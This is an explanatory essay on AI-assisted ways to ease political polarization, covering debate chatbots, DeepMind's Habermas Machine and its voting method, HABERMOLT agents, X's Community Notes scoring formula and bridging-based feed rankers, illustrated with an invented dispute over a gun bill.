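Unlike Ruth and Carl, who are trying to win their argument, participants in the synthetic-contact studies were trying to learn. This difference may matter a great deal. The researchers cite an experiment in which human opponents became less polarized after describing their perfect day to each other, but not after debating their disagreements.

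*Reducing Political Polarization Through Conversations with Artificial Intelligence*, by Hruschka and Appel, reports two preregistered experiments with 1,035 Americans. Participants first gave their views on gun regulation, the war in Ukraine, the budget deficit and energy policy. GPT-4o-mini then argued against each person's most extreme view. One version was blunt and avoided conversational receptiveness. Another acknowledged the participant's view, hedged its own claims and ended its messages with active listening, such as asking questions. A control group chatted pleasantly about firefighters.

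Afterwards, participants rated how they felt about a person who would disagree with them on that issue. Their feelings improved more after using the listening chatbot than after using the blunt one (*d* = 0.55). Those who had used the listening chatbot were also more willing to talk to such a person (*d* = 0.29).

Much of that advantage seems to come from the harm the blunt chatbot did. Compared with the conversation about firefighters, the listening chatbot's effect on warmth was only 0.23. A third chatbot in the first experiment, which was receptive without the added listening, beat the blunt one by 0.55 as well, but did no better on the thermometer than the firefighter chat. So a designer who wants a chatbot to argue for the other side should at least keep it from being rude.

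The blunt and listening chatbots made people's opinions less extreme by about the same amount. Tone therefore affected how people felt about opponents more than it affected whether the arguments changed their opinions. Participants wrote more receptively to a receptive chatbot, but this didn't carry over when they replied to another person's opinion on a different topic. Hruschka and Appel didn't test whether participants could describe their opponents' views more accurately.

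Ruth could also practise making the other side's case herself. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned the test into such an exercise in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*. But this may work less well than expected with an AI partner. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) asked 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own view. Most argued with a chatbot that took the opposite position, and 58 wrote an essay alone.

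Among people who talked with the chatbot, affective polarization fell more for those who defended their own view than for those who played devil's advocate (*d* = 0.21). People who defended their own view with the chatbot also reported understanding the other side's perspective better than people who defended theirs in an essay (*d* = 0.74). But devil's advocates who used the chatbot reported less understanding than those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.53). This may be because devil's advocates hear their own side from the chatbot. When Ruth argues against her own bill, for example, the chatbot defends it. People rated their own understanding, and nobody checked those ratings with an opponent.

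### From a typical opponent to Carl

In most of these experiments, people learned about a party or an unnamed opponent. Suppose that 70% of the people who oppose Ruth's bill fear confiscation and 10% object mainly to the records (the figures are invented). An accurate chatbot would spend most of its time on confiscation. Ruth would understand the bill's opponents better as a group, but she would also become more confident in her mistake about Carl.

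Giving the chatbot Carl's posts wouldn't solve this. He hasn't mentioned the records, so the chatbot would have to guess, and the ASIDE study showed that a model's guesses about the thinking behind people's words often need correcting.

Ruth would do better to ask the chatbot for several reasons why a hunter might oppose the bill, including uncommon ones. If the records are on the list, she can ask Carl whether they worry him. His answer would tell her what he thinks, which a general description of gun owners can't, and the question might show him that she is trying to understand.

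## A statement both sides can endorse: the Habermas Machine

Ruth and Carl could look for a few sentences about the bill that they would both sign, instead of learning to describe each other's views. Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, designed the Habermas Machine to write such statements for groups of people who disagree. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom the designers credit with the idea that rational people will agree if they deliberate under ideal conditions.

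In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested the machine in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred its statements to those of amateur human mediators somewhat more than half the time, and their groups moved closer to agreement. The researchers didn't report testing whether participants could describe each other's views accurately.

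### How the machine writes a statement

The participants never talked to each other. They worked in groups of about five, and each person dealt only with the machine. This resembles caucus mediation, in which a mediator meets each side privately before proposing something to everyone. One question took about 15 minutes:

1. Each person spent five minutes writing an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
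2. A language model read all the opinions and wrote 16 candidate statements for the group.
3. A second, smaller model predicted how each person would rank the candidates, based on what that person had written.
4. A voting rule called the Schulze method combined the predicted rankings and picked a winner. The machine repeated steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements.
5. Participants rated and ranked these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picked the group's favourite.
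6. Each person privately wrote a critique of the favourite. The machine used the critiques to write revised statements, and participants ranked those too.
7. Participants chose between the best initial statement and the best revised one.

The machine therefore runs a simulated election among its own drafts before anyone sees them, which an ordinary chatbot doesn't do when asked for a summary. According to Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, this election contributed more than any other part of the system to the high levels of endorsement.

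Both models were versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model from 2022. The researchers trained the first on statements that earlier participants had rated highly, and the second on the participants' rankings. The trained system did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model given instructions but no special training. Gemini 1.5 Pro is now old, so a general model from 2026 might not need the extra training.

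### A small election

Suppose that a neighbour called Nadia, who opposes any new gun law, joins Ruth and Carl. The machine has three drafts:

- A: The bill should pass as it is.
- B: Background checks should cover private sales, but the state shouldn't keep the records.
- C: The bill should fail and the law should stay as it is.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
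| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Carl | B | C | A |
| Nadia | C | B | A |

Counting first choices gives a three-way tie. The Schulze method instead compares the drafts two at a time. Carl and Nadia prefer B to A, and Ruth and Carl prefer B to C, so B wins both comparisons 2–1 and becomes the group's statement.

Sometimes no draft beats all the others because the results form a circle. For example, seven people might prefer A to B by 5–2, B to C by 5–2, and C to A by 4–3. The method looks at chains of wins and scores each chain by its weakest win. The chain from A to C through B scores 5, while C's direct win over A scores 4, so A wins. With three people and three drafts, every win in a circle is 2–1, so the result is a tie.

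The researchers chose this method partly because near-identical drafts can't split the vote. If the machine wrote B twice in slightly different words, counting only first choices might divide B's supporters and let another draft win.

But all these rankings are predictions. If Carl wrote only about confiscation, as he does in his posts, the second model might reasonably predict that he would rank C first, B second and A last. C would then beat both A and B 2–1, and the machine would pick the draft that rejects the checks Carl is willing to accept.

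*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) also points out that the machine infers which drafts people prefer instead of asking them. Carl can correct a wrong inference in the later steps, when he ranks some statements himself and can mention the records in his critique. Tessler and colleagues (2026) suggest that the system could also show people its predictions and let them correct mistakes, or ask a clarifying question when a prediction is uncertain. A question would probably work better for Carl.

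### The same election with two people

If Nadia leaves, the rankings are A, B, C for Ruth and B, C, A for Carl. Both prefer B to C, so B beats C 2–0. They disagree about A versus B and A versus C, so both contests end 1–1. The vote eliminates C but can't choose between A and B, even though A is Carl's last choice.

The same problem arises with any two people, because every contest between two drafts is either unanimous or tied. Chains of wins don't break the ties, because if both people prefer one draft to a second and the second to a third, they also both prefer the first to the third. The Schulze method can therefore discard only drafts that both people rank below some other draft. If Ruth and Carl ranked 16 drafts in exactly opposite orders, it couldn't discard any.

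Choosing among the remaining drafts requires another method. Drawing lots would give Ruth and Carl draft A half the time. A rule that selects the draft whose lower ranking of the two is highest would give them B, which neither ranks last.

The designers had considered other rules for the machine's predecessor, described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). One gave everyone's predicted approval equal weight, and another used only the predicted approval of the person who disagreed most. Either could settle a tie between two people. But Tessler and colleagues warn that such rules assume the strength of different people's preferences can be compared, and that people might gain by exaggerating. For Ruth and Carl, the tie-breaking rule could matter more than the vote, and the tool's designer has to choose it.

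### How participants judged the statements

The researchers compared the machine with human mediators in 75 groups of six. They picked one person in each group at random to be the mediator, gave that person some training in writing group statements, and promised a bonus for each statement that the group preferred to the machine's. For every question, the other members saw one statement from the machine and one from the mediator, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

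They also endorsed the machine's statements more strongly. The odds of a higher rating were 1.36 times as great. The machine's statements were longer, at about 126 words compared with 105, and length affected ratings, but the difference in endorsement remained when the researchers adjusted for length.

A preference of 56% is a modest advantage over people who had never mediated for a living. This experiment left out the critiques, so it compared only first drafts. It also mainly tested writing, because these mediators just read opinions and wrote a paragraph, while a professional would have talked to people and asked questions.

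The researchers also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the amateurs', better at capturing the majority's view, and less likely to express the writer's own opinion. The article's summary mentions higher ratings for "perceived fairness", but the outsiders saw no significant difference in whether the statements included the minority's view or summarized everyone's opinions fairly, which was the question closest to fair restatement.

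Critiques made the statements more popular. In the three main experiments, with 1,692 participants, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether people simply valued something they had worked on for longer, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then judge statements by two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. People preferred the statements based on the critiques, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

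### How far the groups converged

Before and after each session, participants rated how much they agreed with a position on each question. The researchers measured a group's agreement as

group agreement = the difference between the share who agree and the share who disagree

A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20 points for agreement, one that splits 4–1 scores 60, and a unanimous group scores 100. In the main experiments, agreement rose by an average of about 8 points. The average would rise by the same amount if one group in five moved from a 3–2 split to a 4–1 split. In the first of these experiments, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

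To test whether people would have converged just from reading each other's opinions, the researchers had 372 people read and rate those opinions without seeing any group statements. Agreement in their groups didn't change, which is useful evidence that the statements mattered. But these participants were recruited separately and didn't write critiques, so the group statements weren't the only difference between the two procedures.

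A good statement written by a person may bring opinions together just as well as one written by AI. In the experiment with human mediators, opinions converged by a similar amount in rounds where the group preferred the human's statement. The mediator had done well in those rounds, so we can't infer from them what an average amateur would achieve.

People's own accounts of their views are harder to interpret. After 60% of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed, and after 30% they said it had moved closer to the group's. Yet in two-thirds of rounds they chose the final group statement over their original opinion as the best expression of what they now thought. The statement may have expressed their view better than they had, or it may have been broad enough for people with different views to see their own in it.

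This way of measuring division doesn't suit a pair. Ruth and Carl start on opposite sides, so their agreement score is 0. It can rise only if one of them becomes neutral or changes sides. If they corrected every mistaken belief about each other and still disagreed about the bill, the score would remain 0.

### How much weight the minority got

To see whether the machine favoured the majority, the researchers used a program that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They placed each opinion and group statement on a line between a sentence clearly for the proposal and one clearly against it. They then worked out how far the statement lay from each side:

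statement's position = *w* × minority's average position + (1 − *w*) × majority's average position

Here *w* is the weight given to the minority. Suppose the majority's average is 1 and the minority's is −1. A weight of 0.29 puts the statement at 0.42, and a weight of 0.36 puts it at 0.28, closer to the minority but still on the majority's side.

The researchers found that minorities, who made up 29% of their groups on average, had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements, in proportion to their size. After the critiques, their weight rose to 0.36. The researchers think the first statement tended to appeal to the majority, which led the minority to object and the machine to adjust. The 2022 predecessor's statements also depended on individual opinions. When the researchers secretly left some people's opinions out, those people were more likely to reject the resulting statement.

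The measure is rough, since an opinion's position on the line had a correlation of only 0.64 with the writer's own rating. It also captures little about people's reasons, because a statement can move towards the minority just by putting the majority's case more mildly, without mentioning why the minority disagrees.

Although minorities had extra weight in the revised text, opinions moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29% to 32% of rounds and the minority in 20% to 26%.

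### Whether people converged for good reasons

The average rise in agreement doesn't show why a group came to agree. Its members may have heard a good argument they hadn't considered, but they may also have followed the majority, trusted a well-written paragraph, or read statements that all leaned the same way.

A virtual citizens' assembly gives a little more evidence. In April and May 2023, 200 people chosen to represent the UK population discussed nine questions in small groups over three weekly sessions. Agreement again rose within the groups. On five of the questions, groups that had no contact with each other also tended to shift their opinions in the same direction.

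| The UK should… | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| make it easier for asylum seekers to enter | 39% | 51% |
| encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence is stronger for the first two shifts than for the other three, and the researchers described the whole analysis as exploratory. Views on Brexit didn't change. Separate groups may reach similar conclusions because their members found the same arguments convincing, but a biased machine would also push them in the same direction.

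The researchers tested for this by counting how many of the statements each group saw were more favourable to the proposal than the group's middle opinion. Groups that saw more of these statements were not significantly more likely to move in favour (*p* = .15). In the main experiments, the researchers also found no significant link between seeing more statements on the majority's side and moving towards the majority (*p* = .37).

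These checks make a large bias less likely, but they can't rule out a smaller one. Both estimates leaned slightly in the direction that bias would produce, and both relied on the same rough measure of position. Comparing groups also wouldn't reveal a slight push that was the same for every group. A better test would randomly assign some groups to slightly slanted statements and check whether their opinions shifted in the same direction.

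Even without any slant, a group could agree on something mistaken. The assembly heard no expert testimony, and Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts, keep people on topic or moderate what they say. If the opinions people write are ill-informed or harmful, the machine's statement may be too.

### Agreement without a conversation

Ruth and Carl could go through the whole procedure without talking to each other, which would at least prevent insults. Carl might also admit more to a machine than to someone who has called him paranoid. But Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, argues in CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* that the procedure also removes the part of a discussion in which people learn what others value. He objects that the experiments didn't measure whether participants came to respect or understand each other, so the machine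 may have produced only "the illusion of consensus".

The designers partly accept this. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues write that working through a machine may do little to build trust and empathy, and that resolving a conflict may depend on these more than drafting a document does. This matters for anyone hoping to use the machine in a personal quarrel. But bringing people together doesn't guarantee that they will feel understood. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026), people in live discussions felt no more heard with an AI facilitator than without one.

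Another objection, from Palomo Hernández (2025) in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, is that the machine's design doesn't allow a discussion to end with the discovery that two positions can't be reconciled. On this reading of Habermas, a real discussion requires people to be open to agreement, but they needn't reach it. Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, also questions what kind of agreement a machine can produce.

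Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can consist of things people accept for the purposes of a conversation without deeply believing them. A statement could also say that the group agrees on one point and disagrees on another. Nothing stops the language model from writing this, but the simulated election still has to select it. Compare two possible statements for Ruth and Carl:

- "We both want fewer deaths, and we both respect the rights of responsible gun owners."
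- "We agree that private sales should require a background check. We disagree about whether the state should keep the records."

The second would correct each of them about the other. But if both liked the first better, the vote would discard the second. Optimizing for approval can remove the sentence that would have helped them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* notes that designers could instruct the machine to highlight disagreement instead. They would also need to change what the second model rewards, for example by having it predict whether each person would call a draft an accurate account of the dispute.

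Another complaint is that a system that writes the agreement may take over work that people should do. For this reason, Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, prefer systems that find agreement among statements people wrote themselves. But using people's own words doesn't guarantee a substantive agreement. Connor (2026), in *Computing consensus*, quotes the organizer of a discussion on Polis, a platform where people vote on each other's short comments. The organizer could see no connection between the comments the platform had identified as the consensus.

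Critics also disagree with the designers about what fairness requires. Palomo Hernández calls the machine's approach utilitarian because it maximizes the group's total satisfaction. That describes the 2022 predecessor better, since the Schulze method compares rankings and doesn't add up how strongly people feel. The method therefore also ignores how much each person stands to lose, which Spang and Coeckelbergh object to in *A fair Habermas Machine should account for unequal stakes*. In the three-person election, Nadia's ranking counted as much as Carl's, even if she owns no guns and his name would be in the state's records.

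### Approval and accurate understanding

The best evidence that participants learned about each other is limited to self-reports from surveys after the sessions. According to Tessler and colleagues, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints. They usually felt they had influenced the outcome, and almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) concludes from criticisms of the machine that approval isn't enough, and that people must also be able to trace and challenge how a system represents what they wrote. The Habermas Machine lets them challenge the group's statement, but the statement doesn't show whose opinion each part came from. This protects people's privacy in a group of five, but in a pair, Ruth would assume that anything she hadn't written came from Carl. If the model had added its own compromise, she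 might wrongly credit it to him.

Ruth could guess Carl's views before and after reading the statement. Comparing both sets of guesses with his own answers would show whether she had learned anything. A statement like B could well improve her guesses, because she would see from it that someone objects to the records but accepts the checks.

There are other reasons to be unsure how far the published results apply to a real quarrel. The researchers removed questions that seemed likely to provoke offensive comments, and participants had no history with each other. The machine also relies on people being sincere. Carl might claim to reject every kind of background check to pull the statement his way, and the designers don't know how often people would do this if real decisions depended on the result. They also warn that the second model may misjudge people who write in non-standard English or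 find it hard to explain their views.

The designers expect that one statement for hundreds of people might be short and bland. They propose dividing 1,000 people into 100 groups of ten, finding a statement for each group, and then combining the statements in stages, but they haven't tested this.

### Sending an agent instead

No independent team seems to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that goes further in replacing people's participation with predictions. On its public website, each user has an AI agent that interviews them, remembers their answers, and can then join discussions while they are away. The agent writes an opinion on the user's behalf, may draft a group statement, and ranks the drafts. The Schulze method combines the agents' rankings to pick the winner.

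The agents' opinions were less varied when they wrote from memory than when they had interviewed the user on the topic. On a similarity scale where 1 means the same, pairs of opinions averaged 0.745 without a topic interview and 0.649 with one. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and the people interviewed may already have had more distinctive views. Still, the pattern suggests that an agent that doesn't know what Carl thinks about a subject may write what a language model would typically write.

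Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement and concluded that statements that represent everyone well tend to be too general to act on. They based this on ten discussions, and two language models did the judging.

| Method | How often it represented a user better than a simple AI summary | How specific a plan it gave, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank drafts, Schulze method picks | 62% (GPT), 93% (Claude) | 2.2 (GPT), 1.5 (Claude) |
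| One model writes a statement with instructions to be specific | 26% (GPT), 87% (Claude) | 3.9 (GPT), 2.9 (Claude) |

The GPT model rated the specific statement as representing people much worse, while the Claude model's ratings differed only slightly. The size of this drawback therefore depends heavily on which model is judging, and nobody asked the users themselves.

Simulated people may also agree more easily than real ones. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, took 100 human groups that had discussed a logic puzzle and replaced each participant with an AI agent that started from that person's initial answer. In two follow-up checks designed to make the measurements of people and agents more comparable, the agents reached full agreement more often than the people had, by 34 to 44 percentage points. Their agreement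 didn't indicate that they had found the right answer. A logic puzzle isn't a political dispute, but an agent standing in for Carl might likewise accept a statement that Carl would have refused.

He could correct it afterwards, since HABERMOLT lets users edit anything their agent has written. But only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion had revised one.

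## Ranking posts by their appeal to both sides

The Habermas Machine writes new text for people to agree on. A platform could instead leave people's posts as they are and change which ones others see first. Platforms rank posts largely by how many clicks, likes, comments and shares they expect each post to get. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which hostile posts about the other side got more of these responses. Ruth might therefore have seen Carl's remark about gun safes because it was likely to provoke a reply.

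Bridging-based ranking favours posts likely to appeal to both sides. Its aim, according to a definition quoted in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025), is to "increase mutual understanding and trust across divides". X, formerly Twitter, uses people's votes to choose which fact-checking notes to show under posts. In an experiment with 9,386 people around the 2024 US election, Stray and colleagues mostly used language models rather than votes to judge posts. The experiment slightly reduced affective polarization, but it didn't measurably help people see the other side's point of view.

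### How Community Notes counts votes

In X's Community Notes program, volunteers write short notes that correct a post or add context. Other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful, and X shows it to everyone only if it scores high enough. X originally used a form of majority rule. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) describes a version in which a note passed if at least 84% of raters found it helpful. A large group on one side could therefore get notes shown that the other side rejected.

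In February 2022, X switched to a formula that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) explain in *Birdwatch*, which takes its title from the program's original name:

predicted rating = global mean + rater's term + note's term + (rater's position × note's position)

Ratings count as 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The rater's term adjusts for people who rate everything generously or harshly. The product of the rater's and note's positions accounts for taking sides. It is positive when both are on the same side, which raises the predicted rating. The note's term is what remains, and it measures how helpful people find the note whichever side they are on. The program estimates everyone's position from the ratings, without being given labels for left or right, by placing people who rate the same notes alike close together.

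Suppose that the global mean is 0.5, Ruth is at +1 and Carl is at −1, and both have a rater's term of 0. Ruth rates a note 1 and Carl rates it 0:

- Ruth: 1 = 0.5 + note's term + note's position
- Carl: 0 = 0.5 + note's term − note's position

Adding the two lines gives 1 = 1 + 2 × note's term, so the note's term is 0. The note's position of 0.5 explains the whole difference between them. Now suppose that a second note gets 1 from Ruth and 0.9 from Carl. (A single rater can't give 0.9, but ten people at Carl's position could average 0.9 if eight chose "helpful" and two "somewhat helpful".)

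| | Ruth's rating | Carl's rating | Note's term | Note's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First note | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Second note | 1 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

X shows a note if its term is at least 0.40, so only the second note passes. More votes from Ruth's side wouldn't help the first note. If 90 people at her position rated it 1 and 10 at Carl's rated it 0, it would pass the old rule with 90% approval, but its term would still be 0.

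The real program also pulls every term towards zero, which lowers the scores of notes with few ratings. *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026) uses a penalty chosen to match X's published code. With that penalty, the second note's term would be about 0.42 if it had one rating from each side.

*Auditing the Auditors* (2026) gives the same formula and 0.40 threshold. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, X has since added more models and checks. The first note would also fail one of these checks, which requires a note's position to be between −0.5 and 0.5.

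### What the new rule changed, and what it misses

Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch in 2022. Afterwards, contributors were less cleanly split into two opposing camps, with a measure of the split falling from 0.74 to 0.65. But they also became harsher, and negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total. The researchers suggest that one reason is that new contributors must earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match each note's eventual result, and finding an obvious flaw in a bad note is easier than checking a good one. Other things on the platform changed at the same time, so the new rule may not have caused either shift.

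The rule leaves many posts without a note. Bertani and colleagues cite research finding that only about 13% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one. The notes appeared an average of 26 hours after the post, while a post typically gets half its reposts within about six hours. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, 93.1% of the false election claims that the company NewsGuard examined had no note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026).

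Another weakness is that X gives each person a single position, which mostly tracks left and right. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the basic model to 212.9 million ratings and found that adding a second scale of disagreement improved its predictions. They interpret this scale as measuring trust in institutions, such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among heavily rated notes that barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that also caused little disagreement on the second scale, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Some of the unpublished notes may simply have been less helpful.

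This could matter for Ruth and Carl, because Carl's worry about the records depends partly on how far he trusts the state. A supporter of the bill who distrusts officials might share that worry. If that supporter and Ruth both found a note about the records helpful, they would have agreed despite a real difference in how far they trust the state, but X's model would count them as being on the same side.

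### Notes written by AI

Language models play no part in this formula, but they now write many of the notes. X has allowed AI writers since July 2025, and eight of them produced 50.3% of all visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026, according to the news site Indicator. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) reports that X itself runs the six AI writers that dominate the program. Human contributors can also ask for an AI draft, as Engadget reports in *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*.

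AI can write Community Notes, but people still decide which ones appear. *Scaling human judgment in Community Notes* (2025) proposed this arrangement, and X has kept it, according to a summary of Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*. AI-written notes therefore need people's approval before they appear, unlike the explanations people request from X's chatbot, Grok.

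The best evidence on how each side receives these notes comes from Li and Bakker's *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026). Between November 2025 and January 2026, they ran an AI writer on X that used Grok to search for evidence and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini to write the notes. They compared 1,614 of its notes with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. Raters could tell which notes were the AI's because X labelled them as AI-created.

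Li and Bakker report that raters across the political spectrum preferred the AI's notes, but the size of the preference varied greatly between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, the AI's notes scored about 0.10 higher than human ones among neutral and left-leaning raters, and only about 0.01 higher among right-leaning raters. The advantage was also modest when the same person rated both kinds of note on the same post. In 71.0% of these comparisons the ratings were equal, in 15.8% the AI's note scored higher, and in 13.2% the human's did.

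X's publication rates are a poor guide to whether AI or human notes are better. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) found that X published 18.0% of AI notes between September 2025 and March 2026, more than double the rate for human notes. But in Li and Bakker's sample, X published 13% of the AI's notes and 18% of the human ones. AI writers may only write about posts that enough users have flagged, and R Street compared their notes with all human notes, which cover a different set of posts. Li and Bakker's AI notes were often late because they had to wait for those flags. They received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for human notes, and the formula penalizes notes with few ratings. Columbia Journalism Review reports that, among notes that received any ratings, people judged AI and human notes helpful about equally often.

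The reasons raters gave are more informative for calming an argument. Raters marked the AI's notes as argumentative or biased less often than human notes (15.4% against 22.3%), and more often as citing good sources. But they also more often said the AI's notes weren't needed (36.6% against 25.7%), often because the AI had treated a joke or an opinion as a factual claim. Carl's line about the police emptying every gun safe in the county is an exaggerated prediction, and a note correcting it as a factual claim could easily make him angrier.

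### Five ways to change a feed

Community Notes needs many votes from both sides, which most posts and comments never get. Stray and colleagues therefore tested rankers that could choose posts without waiting for votes. Participants installed a Chrome extension that sent the top posts in their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds to the researchers' server, which could reorder or remove them or add others. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five rankers or to a comparison group that kept the platforms' own rankings.

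| Ranker | What it did | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments | Reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Reordered posts and comments | The same qualities, with deductions for insults, threats, fearmongering, moral outrage and similar content |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts and sometimes added more | Political posts likely to interest both parties |
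| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts | Posts that contradict political stereotypes |
| Add News | Added news posts, up to 15% of the feed | Topics the user already saw, from 95 reliable outlets |

The first two use Perspective, a set of Google classifiers that score a text for particular qualities. The scores for the qualities in the table come from a language model trained on people's ratings of online comments. Uprank Bridging takes the average of its six good qualities. The other ranker uses

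score = average of good qualities − ½ × blame − ½ × toxicity

Here blame covers fearmongering, stereotyping, scapegoating, moral outrage and language that treats people as outsiders. Toxicity includes insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity.

Suppose that Ruth writes movingly about her daughter's lockdown drill and ends by insulting gun owners. A neighbour politely asks what will happen to the records. With these invented scores, the two rankers would put the comments in opposite orders:

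| | Good qualities | Blame | Toxicity | Uprank Bridging | Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth's story | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| The neighbour's question | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For Diverse Approval, GPT-4o mini scored each post from 1 to 5 on how valuable, interesting and engaging an average Republican would find it, and again for an average Democrat. A post counted as bridging if both scores were at least 3, and its bridging score was the lower of the two, so a post with two 4s ranked above one with a 5 and a 3. This resembles Community Notes, except that it uses a model's predictions instead of users' ratings. The researchers didn't systematically check those predictions, and the chatbots in the synthetic-contact studies exaggerated how far apart the parties are.

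Challenging Stereotypes used GPT-4o to find surprising posts, such as one reporting that Texas produces more solar energy than California. It also chose posts a user would probably disagree with from sources they usually agreed with, and the reverse. Like Kim and colleagues' chatbots with unexpected opinions, these posts could give a misleading picture of a party.

Add News drew a quarter of its posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones, then used a language model to match them to each user's interests. It did not assess whether a post would appeal to both sides.

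### What changed during the election

The main measure of affective polarization combined the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people would be having friends from each party. Across all five rankers, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations relative to the comparison group. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by about 1.5 degrees, from an average of around 40.

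The table gives the results for each ranker, with an asterisk where *p* is below .05. The first two columns of numbers are in standard deviations.

| Ranker | Affective polarization | Quality of experiences on the platforms | Minutes per day on X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
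| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |

The effect on polarization is probably real but very small. All five estimates are in the same direction, which would be somewhat unlikely if none of the rankers worked. But the researchers measured ten main outcomes, so one result this strong is less convincing than it would be alone. The fall of 1.5 degrees is not statistically significant by the usual standard, and the data are consistent with anything from a fall of 3 degrees to no change. Part of the fall also seems to come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which wouldn't improve Ruth's opinion of Carl.

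Only two rankers, "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic", had a significant effect individually. Their lead over the other rankers is too small to show that they work better. "Add News" did as well as any of the rankers that looked for bridging posts, so ordinary news from a balanced list of sources may be enough to produce an effect of this size.

People reported slightly worse experiences overall (−0.038 standard deviations) on questions such as whether they had learned something useful or seen content that was bad for the world. Only Add News and Challenging Stereotypes clearly worsened people's experiences. Stray and colleagues suggest that people disliked negative news, or missed posts from accounts they followed. Missing those posts does not fully explain the decline, since Diverse Approval also replaced posts but had little effect on people's experiences.

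The researchers report that the five rankers together cut daily use by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and increased it by 0.32 minutes on X. These figures look wrong, because they are almost identical to those given for the two Perspective rankers alone. A simple average of the five separate estimates gives falls of 0.29 minutes on Facebook and 0.12 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.13 on X. Either way, the changes amount to seconds per day, so a platform would have little reason to fear losing users.

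The rankers had no detectable effect on the outcomes closest to understanding: whether participants found it difficult to see things from the other party's point of view, whether they thought it important to try, and how much they guessed the other party supports violence. Surveys have measured misperceptions of that support. With the Challenging Stereotypes ranker, which was supposed to correct such errors, people's guesses rose slightly, but the increase could be due to chance (*p* < .1).

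A platform-wide change could have larger effects, because the extension didn't work on phones and couldn't change what other people posted. If every feed rewarded respectful posts, politicians and journalists might write more of them, but no experiment of this kind can test that. The researchers call this a six-month experiment, but no ranker had run for more than about four and a half months by the final survey.

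### A shorter experiment that hid hostile posts

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, had used a similar browser extension to change X feeds in the summer of 2024. Their language model looked for hostile posts rather than bridging ones. It checked each political post for eight kinds of hostile or antidemocratic content, such as contempt for the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to working together. Posts with at least four kinds counted as hostile.

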